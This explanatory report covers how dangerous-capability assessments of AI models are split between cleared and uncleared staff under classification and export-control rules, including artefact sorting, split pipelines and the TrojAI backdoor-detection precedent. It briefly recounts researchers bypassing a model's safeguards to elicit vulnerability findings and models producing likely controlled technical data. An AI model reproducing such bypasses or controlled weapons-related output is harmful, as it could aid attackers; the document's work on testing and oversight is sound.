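# Dividing Dangerous-Capability Assessment of AI Between Cleared and Uncleared Staff

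## What a split assessment team is and why teams are split

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Some of these tests use controlled content, which is material that law or contract allows only some people to see because it is classified, export-controlled or confidential to a developer. Many of the people who are best at testing AI models are not allowed to see it because they are foreign, have no security clearance or work for a company without access to it.

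In a split assessment team, people with access to controlled content handle it, and everyone else does the work that doesn't require it. For instance, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested Anthropic's Claude models in a top secret environment from April 2024, and Anthropic did not disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

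Such a split could make evaluations less accurate, because the people who build the test may never see the real test items. It could also stop people learning from one another, because those who see the results may not be free to explain them.

### One assessment, step by step

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model would help a few people without scientific training make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated tests, expert red-teaming (specialists probe the model by hand), and human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it. The automated test is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

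An assessment begins with a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what he already knows and which weapon he wants. The result depends on these choices, because an AI model that doesn't help a virologist may still help someone without scientific training a good deal. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) has evaluators define the class of attacker and the range of attacks, then ask whether access to the AI model improves attack plans beyond what public tools allow. A team can write a decent threat model from open literature, but often only intelligence services know what real groups have tried and where they got stuck, so this step sometimes needs controlled content.

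The team then needs test items. Virologists with doctorates wrote the 322 questions of the VCT, a well-known test of the know-how needed to work in a virology laboratory. Items can also be much longer. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes evaluators who ask a model to design pathogen sequences and draft matching lab protocols, and others who have it engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in. Engineering the stand-in is a proxy task, an open item meant to demand the same skill as a controlled one without its sensitive content. Writing proxy tasks takes subject knowledge but no clearance, while writing items about the actual pathogens may take both.

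Every test item needs an answer key, and the key is often more sensitive than the question. For example, the question "Which step of this procedure will fail?" reveals little, but the correct answer would help someone fix the procedure.

The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, records its answers and scores them. Building it is ordinary engineering that requires knowing the format of the tasks and answers (multiple choice, free text, a file of code) but not their subject matter. In principle, a harness that works on questions from a chemistry exam will also work on secret ones.

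Elicitation is harder to assign to either cleared or uncleared staff. It covers the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out the most a model can do, and it matters because a model that refuses or misunderstands a question can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies in nine countries and the EU), suggests that evaluators adjust their prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals or improve the model's grasp of the task. To do that, someone has to read the model's answers, which may be controlled, and many of the engineers with the necessary skill are uncleared. They can practise on proxy tasks, but a prompt that works on those may not work on the real items.

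Running the evaluation also takes only engineering skill. But once the real items are on a machine, that machine, the people monitoring it, and anyone who has to debug a crash on a particular item belong on the controlled side.

Grading requires the answer key. Software can do much of the grading, often with another language model as the judge, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. If the test items are controlled, the people doing this check need access to controlled information. They may need it even if every question was open, because a model trained entirely on public data can combine what it has learned into something new that export law may control, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out.

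Interpretation turns a score into a judgement about risk. Forty per cent on a hard test may be alarming or meaningless, depending on the attacker in the threat model and on what the missed questions were about. So this step needs controlled content wherever the threat model or the items did. The international guidance leaves interpretation out of its scope; the draft guidance that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026 does give analysis and reporting a section of their own. (NIST is the US standards agency.)

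Finally, the report goes to whoever must decide about the model, meaning the developer and perhaps government officials. Companies can work with these officials voluntarily under an executive order of June 2, 2026. A detailed report needs controlled content, but a short verdict may not need any.

### Four barriers

Classification is the most familiar barrier. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), a person may see classified information only if they have a clearance (a favourable official decision based on a background investigation), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a demonstrated need to know. For the last condition, someone who already holds the information must determine that the person requires that specific information for a lawful and authorized government function. A clearance alone therefore does not entitle a missile engineer to see a file on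 nerve agents.

The US federal rule for contractors (32 CFR 117.10) doesn't allow an AI company to simply get clearances for its whole evaluation team. Companies must limit their requests to the minimum number of people the work requires, and they may not use them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". The company itself must also be approved before any employee can see classified information.

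Restricted Data is a separate category with its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the Act's definition: all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. An Energy Department booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, traces the law to the belief that nuclear weapons were so destructive that only extraordinary measures would slow their spread.

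The important word for evaluators is "all". Ordinary classification starts with an official's decision, but Restricted Data is classified without one, which is why people call it "born classified". The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* extends this reading to information that no US agency created. On that reading, if a model on an ordinary laptop produces a correct and still secret detail of a weapon design, the transcript is classified before anyone has looked at it. The uncleared person who typed the prompt then has classified information, and may not know enough physics to recognize it.

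Export control works by nationality. The relevant rules are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military ones. Under both, an export can occur without anything crossing a border. According to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing the person the material or discussing it with them can count as a release. The ITAR are stricter about nationality and treat a release as an export to every country where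 the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

Some sharing with foreign staff needs no licence. The EAR do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research. *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, older guidance from the Commerce Department's BIS, explains that a company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national only if it would need one to send that technology to the person's home country. For certain biological technologies, this means no licence is needed for citizens of the Australia Group's 43 members, mostly Western allies, which coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports. But a company's confidential test results are not published information, and the ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents.

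Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this barrier does a lot of harm in practice. An initial authorization can take a month or more, and competition pushes AI companies to finish an evaluation in weeks, so a company must delay its release, drop its foreign experts or risk breaking the law. They can cite OpenAI's complaint to the White House in October 2025 about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". But their case rests mostly on a reading of the rules. They name no evaluation that a late licence stopped and no evaluator who was penalized, and they note that both agencies can issue authorizations lasting several years. The legal risk looks real, but nobody knows how many tests it has spoiled. The government can also widen the barrier quickly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could use its newest models,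 according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The remaining barrier is the developer's confidentiality, which comes from contracts and commercial caution. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and not much time. Two of them, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers impose these limits because the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words can reveal its size and architecture, because knowledge of its safety filters would help an attacker, and because an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Unlike the legal barriers,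 this is one that a developer can lift itself by signing an agreement.

### Three groups of people

A team divided only by clearance can break export law, because the law can restrict sharing a file with staff of certain nationalities even when the file is unclassified.

A team might consist of an American chemist with a clearance, a software engineer with a green card, and a Canadian virologist on a work visa. The engineer and the virologist are both uncleared, but under export law the virologist is a foreign person and the engineer is a US person. The term "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents and protected people such as refugees. BIS's *Deemed exports* confirms that the deemed-export rule does not apply to permanent residents. If the chemist emails both of them an unclassified note on how the model could help turn a pathogen into a military weapon, the engineer is allowed to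 read it, but the virologist's copy may be an unlicensed export to Canada.

| Material | Cleared citizen | Uncleared US person | Foreign person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified, not nuclear | Yes, with need to know | No, apart from rare limited access for non-citizens | No, apart from the same rare limited access |
| Restricted Data | Yes, if the responsible agency grants access | No | No, even with limited access |
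| Export-controlled, unclassified | Yes | Yes | Only with a licence, or where the rules require none |
| Developer's secrets | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees and export law allows |

The engineer may read a great deal of export-controlled material, but she ordinarily cannot get a clearance until she becomes a citizen. An uncleared American in the same job could apply for one. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Pentagon's security agency (DCSA), states that "Non-U.S. citizens do not qualify for a security clearance."

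The Limited Access Authorization is a narrow exception. The contractor rule in the eCFR reserves it for rare cases in which a non-citizen has unusual expertise that is urgently needed for a specific government contract and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. It never covers Restricted Data or intelligence information. According to DCSA, it goes no higher than the Secret level and ends with the project, and the employer must first obtain a written disclosure decision or an export licence, because the authorization does not count as either. The 1995 order in the Federal Register also requires that investigators be able to check the person's last ten years, although an agency head may make exceptions for substantial national security interests. An agency might go through this process for one irreplaceable toxicologist, but it is impractical for staffing an engineering team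 and of no use for nuclear weapons work.

### Four designs

In a split pipeline, uncleared staff of any nationality build the harness and the proxy tasks outside the controlled environment, and cleared staff run and grade the controlled tests inside it. The uncleared staff can then work without restrictions from classification, Restricted Data or export control rules, provided that the error reports they receive contain no controlled information.

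A secure reading room lets approved people consult material under supervision without copying or removing it, which mainly addresses a developer's concern about leaks. Export controls can still apply to a foreign evaluator in the room, because letting them see controlled material can itself count as a release.

A sanitized summary is a version of controlled findings that someone with access has rewritten so that people without access may read it. Once an authorised official has approved the text, classification no longer restricts who can read the summary, but export controls still can.

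Rotating cleared reviewers join the team for a limited period, examine the controlled part of the assessment and tell the team whatever judgement they are free to share. They can review classified material, and Restricted Data if their access extends to it, so the rest of the team doesn't need clearances.

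## Sorting the material by who may see it

Before a team can divide an assessment, it has to decide who may see each artefact, meaning each file, log, message and model output that the assessment uses or produces. Sorting whole tests is not enough, because one biology test may include code that anyone can read, questions that only US persons can read and an answer key that only cleared reviewers can read.

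### The sorting procedure

The team begins by listing its artefacts. These include the questions and the answer key, as well as by-products that are easy to miss, such as a crash log containing part of a question, prompts saved from an earlier run, a grader's notes, or a chat message about a surprising answer.

The team then records where each artefact came from. Material from a government agency arrives with classification markings and contract terms, which the team must follow. Material that a company's own staff wrote is usually unclassified, because Executive Order 13526 (2009), the main US order on classification, covers only information owned by, controlled by or produced for the government. But an author with a clearance may have drawn on classified knowledge, and on the broad reading of the law, anyone can produce Restricted Data.

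The classification check comes next. Agencies keep classification guides, which list the classified facts about a subject and the level of each. Some guides are themselves classified, so uncleared staff may be unable to do this check. A cleared reviewer compares the artefact with the guide and takes doubtful cases to the agency that issued it. The artefact stays on the controlled side until the agency answers.

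The next step for unclassified artefacts is a check against the export rules. It makes sense to start with the ITAR, because the EAR don't apply to information that the State Department controls. As Bloomfield and colleagues explain, the ITAR cover information required to design, develop, produce or operate military items, including biological agents modified for military use. The EAR cover information necessary to develop, produce or use items on the Commerce Department's list, which includes certain pathogens and toxins.

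A test on nuclear topics may also fall under 10 CFR Part 810, the Energy Department's rule on unclassified nuclear technology. It too can treat sharing with a foreign national inside the United States as a transfer abroad. Sharing ordinary reactor technology with citizens of many friendly countries doesn't need specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy, but sharing non-public technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel with a citizen of any foreign country does.

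If one of these rules seems to apply, the team checks whether an exclusion exempts the artefact, and then whether the colleague's nationality means a licence is required. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* estimates that a typical determination takes hours of expert work. A team with thousands of transcripts can't spend that long on each one, so it has to sort them in batches and give each batch the strictest treatment that anything in it is likely to need.

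For every decision, the team records the artefact and its version, the rule, the person who decided, the date and the groups who may have access. The record matters because civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable for a release it never intended. It also helps the team find the affected files quickly when a rule changes.

After the model has run, the team repeats the procedure for the outputs. It can't sort them in advance, since nobody knows what the model will write.

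### What the exclusions cover

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology falls outside the EAR once it has been made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This includes material in a library open to the public or a subscription that anyone can buy. Colleagues of any nationality may therefore see a question copied from a journal article.

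The exclusion for fundamental research is easier to lose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The results must also be intended for publication. Once a company decides to keep the results restricted or proprietary, any technology in them that is otherwise within the scope of the EAR becomes subject to the regulations.

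Most dangerous-capability results don't qualify for the exclusion for published material. A company that finds its model can troubleshoot a dangerous procedure won't publish the transcript, so it loses the exclusion that would have let a foreign colleague read it. Publishing the transcript would restore the exclusion but also make the transcript available to everyone else.

Even without the exclusion, a confidential result is export-controlled only if it contains technology in the regulatory sense. A score of 60 per cent doesn't help anyone produce a pathogen, but a transcript with a working laboratory protocol might.

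A developer that sponsors outside evaluators' research may review the paper without ending the exclusion, provided it checks only for its own secrets. A general right to block publication would end the exclusion. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so a controlled protocol that the developer gives a university team remains controlled.

Restricting the team can also backfire. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its researchers that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship-based limits on who may join the project. A university group that agrees to keep foreign students off an evaluation as a precaution may bring its results under export control.

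The ITAR exclusion is narrower. It is for research at universities, so an evaluator employed by an AI company probably can't use it. Even a university loses the exclusion if it accepts restrictions on publication or takes government money that comes with specific controls on access, according to the text Stony Brook University quotes for its staff.

A team can avoid much of this by writing questions that are safe to publish. The best-known early attempt is the WMDP benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024 with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The question writers targeted knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or needed to acquire it. Experts filtered out sensitive items, and the team checked the set against US export controls (the ITAR and the EAR) before releasing it. Anyone can use WMDP, but it measures dangerous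 knowledge only indirectly, because the screening removed the questions that would have tested it most directly.

### Controlled answers from public data

A model trained on public text can still give export-controlled answers, partly because it can combine public facts into something new. Just Security gives two further reasons. Some training data may count as published under the EAR but fail the ITAR's stricter test, which depends on particular channels such as bookshops and libraries. And a reply to one user isn't a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

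The Law Reform Institute, where two of Bloomfield's co-authors work, tested this. It worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department which items fall under the ITAR, and asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers asked only straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards.

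The institute's test shows that the problem exists, but not how large it is. The institute understandably hasn't disclosed the categories, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and the items weren't designed to check whether the answers were right. "Probably controlled" is also one expert's reading, and neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when the article appeared. Still, an evaluation team tries to get the most dangerous answers it can, so it should expect more controlled output than the institute got by simply asking.

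Combining files can have the same effect. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification. For example, a team might keep a list of question topics, the model's score on each, and a note on which topics the sponsoring agency asked for. Each file may be harmless alone, but together they could reveal which weapons the agency worries about and which steps the model can already help with.

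Sorting files one by one misses those that are sensitive only in combination, so a cleared reviewer should also look at whole folders, and look again whenever someone merges two folders or builds a dashboard that displays them side by side. Mistakes here usually show up late, when a reviewer blocks a report even though all its sources had already passed.

### A worked example

Suppose a US company tests whether a new model could help someone create a biological threat. Its staff write some questions from published papers and others from unpublished laboratory know-how. A government agency adds a few classified questions, which cleared staff run in an approved facility. The model is not export-controlled. One of the company's virologists is a Canadian on a work visa, and so counts as a foreign person under US export rules.

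| Artefact | Cleared citizen | Uncleared US person | Foreign person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code with no test items in it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions from published papers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer key that only repeats those papers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions and key from unpublished know-how | Yes | Yes | If no licence is needed, or with one |
| Transcripts from the company's questions, not yet screened | Yes | Yes | No |
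| The same transcripts after screening | Yes | Yes | Uncontrolled ones; the rest as for unpublished know-how |
| The agency's questions and answer key | With need to know | No | No |
| Transcripts and grader notes from the agency's questions | With need to know | No | No |
| Crash logs from the classified run | With need to know | After release review | After release review and an export check |
| Aggregate score on the agency's questions | With need to know | After release review | After release review and an export check |
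| Public summary of the assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a nuclear test, the uncleared engineer should not read unscreened transcripts either, because the model might have produced Restricted Data.

The harness can be open to everyone only while it contains no real questions. If an engineer pastes a failing test item into the code to reproduce a bug, the whole repository can no longer be open. Searching the code for text from the controlled items would catch this, but a cleared person has to run the search inside the controlled environment because the search terms are also controlled.

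The company may not need a licence to show the virologist the unpublished know-how if the EAR apply, but it needs one if the ITAR apply.

### Whether export rules hinder biosecurity testing

The licensing delays that Bloomfield and colleagues describe in Lawfare, a legal site, can add up because one evaluation may need several authorizations. For example, a Canadian researcher might design prompts about a toxin, an American contractor might share a test protocol with a British employee of the AI company, and a European academic might read the results. Each exchange may be a separate export, possibly regulated by a different agency with its own criteria. If the test reveals a weakness, fixing the model's safeguards may involve more such exchanges.

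Americans face some legal risk as well. The EAR forbid US persons to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think that testing a model by asking it for such help should not count as a violation, but they want the Commerce Department to confirm this so that cautious researchers don't avoid the hardest questions.

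They propose guidance with guaranteed response times, followed by an exemption for approved organisations. These organisations would screen their staff, keep evaluation records for the government, accept audits and take foreign specialists only from low-risk countries.

The same paper also gives part of the opposing case. A company may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users, which is a reason to test the model thoroughly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts more weight on what existing controls can do. It points out that US rules have for decades prohibited exports that the exporter knows will support certain weapons work, whatever the technology, and it thinks these rules can address some threats from AI. This doesn't answer the complaint about delays, but it is a reason to prefer a narrow exemption to a broad one.

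Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* comes closer to a reply, though it builds on the same research into model outputs. It notes that defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under the deemed-export rule for decades, and it argues that most employees of an AI company will never need controlled information.

The Lawfare argument seems strongest for ITAR material and for experts from outside the Australia Group. For a Canadian or British biologist working with EAR material, the law may already allow what Lawfare proposes, and the remaining problem is that few people can say with confidence which regulation applies.

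### When the model itself is controlled

So far the model has been a tool that everyone on the team may use. In June 2026 that assumption failed for Anthropic.

The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report.

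On June 12 at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic mentioned no exception for safety testing. It shut off both models for all its customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

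The two sides disagreed about the danger. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. It later reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models, some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, though the company had an obvious interest in that result.

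The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his letter as also covering those organisations' foreign employees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, adds that it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

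The directive's legality remains doubtful. The deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), architecture or code. The Commerce Department could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. A company sued over the directive on June 23, but the withdrawal came a week later. The official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). A team therefore has to plan for another such order at short notice, even if a court might eventually strike it down.

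The damage an order does to a split team depends on what the order controls. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling the weights, particular outputs, and any access to the running model. If the government controls only the weights, foreign builders can still query the model through its ordinary interface. If it controls certain outputs, the team can screen transcripts before sharing them. But if it controls all access, splitting the team doesn't work, because a foreign colleague may not use the model at all, even if sensitive files are kept from her.

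She could still write harness code, but she couldn't run it on the model it was for. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction may also cover indirect use through internal tools, automated agents and any system that passes prompts to the model. If it does, an American colleague couldn't get round it by giving her access through a shared testing tool. Outside testers would have the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but under the directive its foreign staff could not have repeated that work without a licence.

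The best preparation is probably to build and debug the harness on a model that remains open to everyone, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in June, and then have US persons run it on the controlled model. Most of the engineering won't have to be repeated, but the elicitation will, since prompts that draw the strongest performance from one model may not work on another.

The harness should also record which model produced each answer. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic now sends it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A harness that ignores the notice would attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

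### Technology control plans and vetting

In the more usual case, the model is open but some of its outputs aren't. Companies in other industries handle this kind of split with a technology control plan, a written procedure that applies the sorting by setting out who may have access to controlled technology and under what conditions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks in such a plan for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

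An aerospace firm can log who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. An AI company therefore needs to log what employees ask its internal models and what the models answer. If a foreign employee's transcript turns out to contain controlled technology, the company can use the log to see what she saw and report it to the government. The log is then sensitive too, and belongs on the sorted list.

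Just Security recommends screening people according to what they could access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons and cyberattacks would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy the model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face something close to a government security investigation.

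Companies may struggle to vet candidates alone. California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, requires an employer that commissions certain outside background reports to tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and to offer them a copy of the report. A counterintelligence firm may not want the candidate to read its findings.

The government has offered some help with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the directive to Anthropic, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, a deadline that passed in early October 2026. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", along with joint red-teaming and shared threat intelligence. The memorandum doesn't mention foreign employees, but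 Just Security suggests the partnerships could be used to vet them. The government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access. However, the memorandum doesn't oblige any agency to vet anyone, and a favourable result would not replace an export licence.

Vetting also can't help everyone. The EAR has licence exceptions that cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but none comparable for Chinese nationals, and the State Department's policy under the ITAR is to deny them licences. A company can't always tell in advance which regulation an output will fall under, so Just Security expects it to keep some employees out of work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, while letting them use the model for other things. A Chinese engineer could then build the harness and test it on harmless questions, but not see the model's answers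 to the real ones.

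## Splitting the pipeline between uncleared builders and cleared operators

A split pipeline passes files between two computer environments. Uncleared builders prepare the harness on the unclassified low side, and cleared operators run it on the classified high side. Software moves to the high side after an inspection, but very little comes back, because everything that leaves the high side must pass release review, a check by an authorised official.

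### The IARPA precedent

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, has split work in a similar way for years. Its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, looked for trojans, hidden backdoors that make an AI model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), university and company teams, which IARPA calls performers, wrote programs to detect trojans. A separate team at NIST prepared the AI models for testing those programs. It published some of the models for practice, withheld the rest, and ran the performers' programs on the withheld models itself.

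IARPA's DIVA programme, on recognising activities in video from several cameras, divided its data in the same way. It filmed more than 100 actors at a training centre. NIST kept part of the footage for its own tests, and the public could use the rest. In SCISRS, a programme on protecting data in secure facilities, companies built the systems and two government labs, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tested them, according to ExecutiveBiz. According to HSToday's *NIST Launches New AI Evaluation Platform*, NIST has since opened a similar service that tests AI models on unseen data in fields such as genomics.

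These programmes show that people can write working software for data they have never seen, as TrojAI's builders did with more than two dozen datasets. But those builders had an easier job than builders of a weapons test would. NIST designed each round's public and hidden models together, so the practice models closely resembled the hidden ones. The hidden models also weren't classified. NIST held them back to keep the contest fair and automatic, and promised in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) to publish the first round's test data once the round was over. A leak would have spoiled the contest but broken no secrecy law, so NIST could return results automatically, without an official reading them first.

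### Work on the low side

The two sides first agree on an interface specification, which sets out what the harness will receive and what it must produce. It covers the format of a question, any attached files, the tools the model may use, the limits on time and memory, where answers go and the permitted error codes. This may be the only description of the real items that the builders ever get. The specification needs release review because someone who has seen the items has to help write it.

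In the first four rounds of TrojAI, according to NIST, a performer's program received four file locations: the model to examine, some example images, a scratch folder and an output file for one probability. By the tenth round, the specification had twelve settings. A team can expect its specification to grow too, and should number the versions so that builders and operators don't work from different ones. NIST also gave performers a small working example to copy, which probably prevented more mistakes than the written rules did.

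The specification must also define how to handle missing answers. TrojAI's server filled in a probability of 0.5, which amounts to "don't know", but a dangerous-capability test has no such neutral value. If the harness counts a missing answer as wrong, every crash makes the model look safer. The harness should instead record the answer as missing and report how many there were.

The builders next need proxy tasks, both to test the software and to rehearse elicitation. The subject hardly matters when testing the software, since even a question about baking bread can reveal that the harness cuts off long answers. Subject and difficulty matter a great deal for rehearsing elicitation, so it is worth writing a separate set of tasks for each purpose. The software set should include awkward items, such as empty fields, very long tables, chemical formulas and files in the wrong format, because the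 builders can't know which of these the real items contain.

The builders then test the harness on a copy of the high-side machine, with the same operating system and library versions and no internet connection. TrojAI's "smoke test" server ran each program briefly on a little public data so that performers could check whether it worked in NIST's set-up. DIVA's builders had to run their programs on a shared validation set on their own machines and submit the output. NIST repeated the run and compared the two outputs. NIST's *CLI Programming Primer* advised builders to run the validation command often while they worked.

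A split pipeline should use that comparison too. If the operators start by running the open proxy tasks on the high side and get different output from the builders, the cause is the environment rather than the controlled items.

### Transfer, run and grading

Before the transfer, someone on the controlled side inspects the software for malicious code, attempts to reach a network and missing parts. NIST faced a mild version of this problem when it ran what Reese and colleagues call "somewhat untrusted code" on government machines. It required a named contact at each performer's institution. Each program arrived as a container, a single file holding the program and every library it needs, and ran in its own virtual machine with the network switched off. Classified facilities will probably inspect more strictly, and some use a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction.

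The harness has to work without outside connections once it is on the classified network. One that downloads a library at start-up, or sends answers to a commercial model for grading, will run on the unclassified network but fail on the classified one. Any model used for grading has to be moved onto the classified network too, and so does the model under test, which requires the developer's consent. In May 2026 CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement gives no detail on who builds the test software.

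After the proxy run, the operators convert the controlled questions into the agreed format and check them automatically against the specification. They should run five or ten items first, which is enough to reveal a fault that affects every item. Then they run the full set and grade it, checking a sample of the automated scores by hand. The operators send the builders whatever error report the rules permit, and the builders repair the harness and send back a new version.

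### Who writes the proxy tasks

Uncleared builders can write proxies from open literature without any review, but they have to guess what the real items require. A cleared author who has read the real items doesn't have to guess, but her choice of topics may reflect that secret material, so each proxy she writes needs release review.

A compromise seems best for most teams. A cleared specialist writes a page describing how many steps the real items take, which tools they need, how long the answers are and how much laboratory judgement they require. That page goes through release review once. The builders write proxies to match it, and the specialist reads them and returns a short, permitted verdict such as "too easy".

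DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published on October 28, 2026, had a similar division of work. It came out of a research agreement Scale signed in February 2025 with CAISI, which has since become CAISSI. According to Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026), government experts informed the scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, developed the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the same request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the field, and Scale has withheld the questions so that models can't learn them in advance.

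Scale ran roughly 30 models on it. They averaged about 50 per cent, and the best reached about 67 per cent. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32 per cent on such tasks when working alone and about 48 per cent with a model's help.

Scale reports the findings more fully in a paper, *DualChem: Measuring LLM Uplift and Dual-Use Risk Awareness in Chemistry*. Neither Sehwag's announcement nor FedScoop's article mentions controlled content, classified questions or cleared staff. DualChem is therefore evidence that a government can steer outside question writers, but not that a split pipeline works. An agency could build a split pipeline by using DualChem as the open half and writing controlled questions in the same categories.

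Older open benchmarks make weaker proxies. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer reveal differences in what models can do, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. If a model already answers every proxy correctly, the builders can't tell whether a new prompt has improved anything.

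The format can also be wrong. *SciHazard* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks, including WMDP, for testing factual recall rather than realistic misuse. A harness that has only handled multiple-choice questions may well break when the controlled task requires a model to work for an hour with laboratory software.

### Who does the elicitation

Elicitation has to start on the unclassified side, where most of the skilled people are, but they won't see which of their prompts fail on the real test items.

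Uncleared builders can prepare for this by sending cleared operators a range of methods instead of one finished prompt. From its ninth round, TrojAI required performers to list every adjustable setting and its permitted values in a separate file, so that other people could tune the program without changing the code. Programs also needed a "configure mode", in which they relearned their settings from a new batch of models. A harness could choose its prompt in a similar way, for example by trying 20 prompts on a few controlled items and using the one that gets the best answers for the rest.

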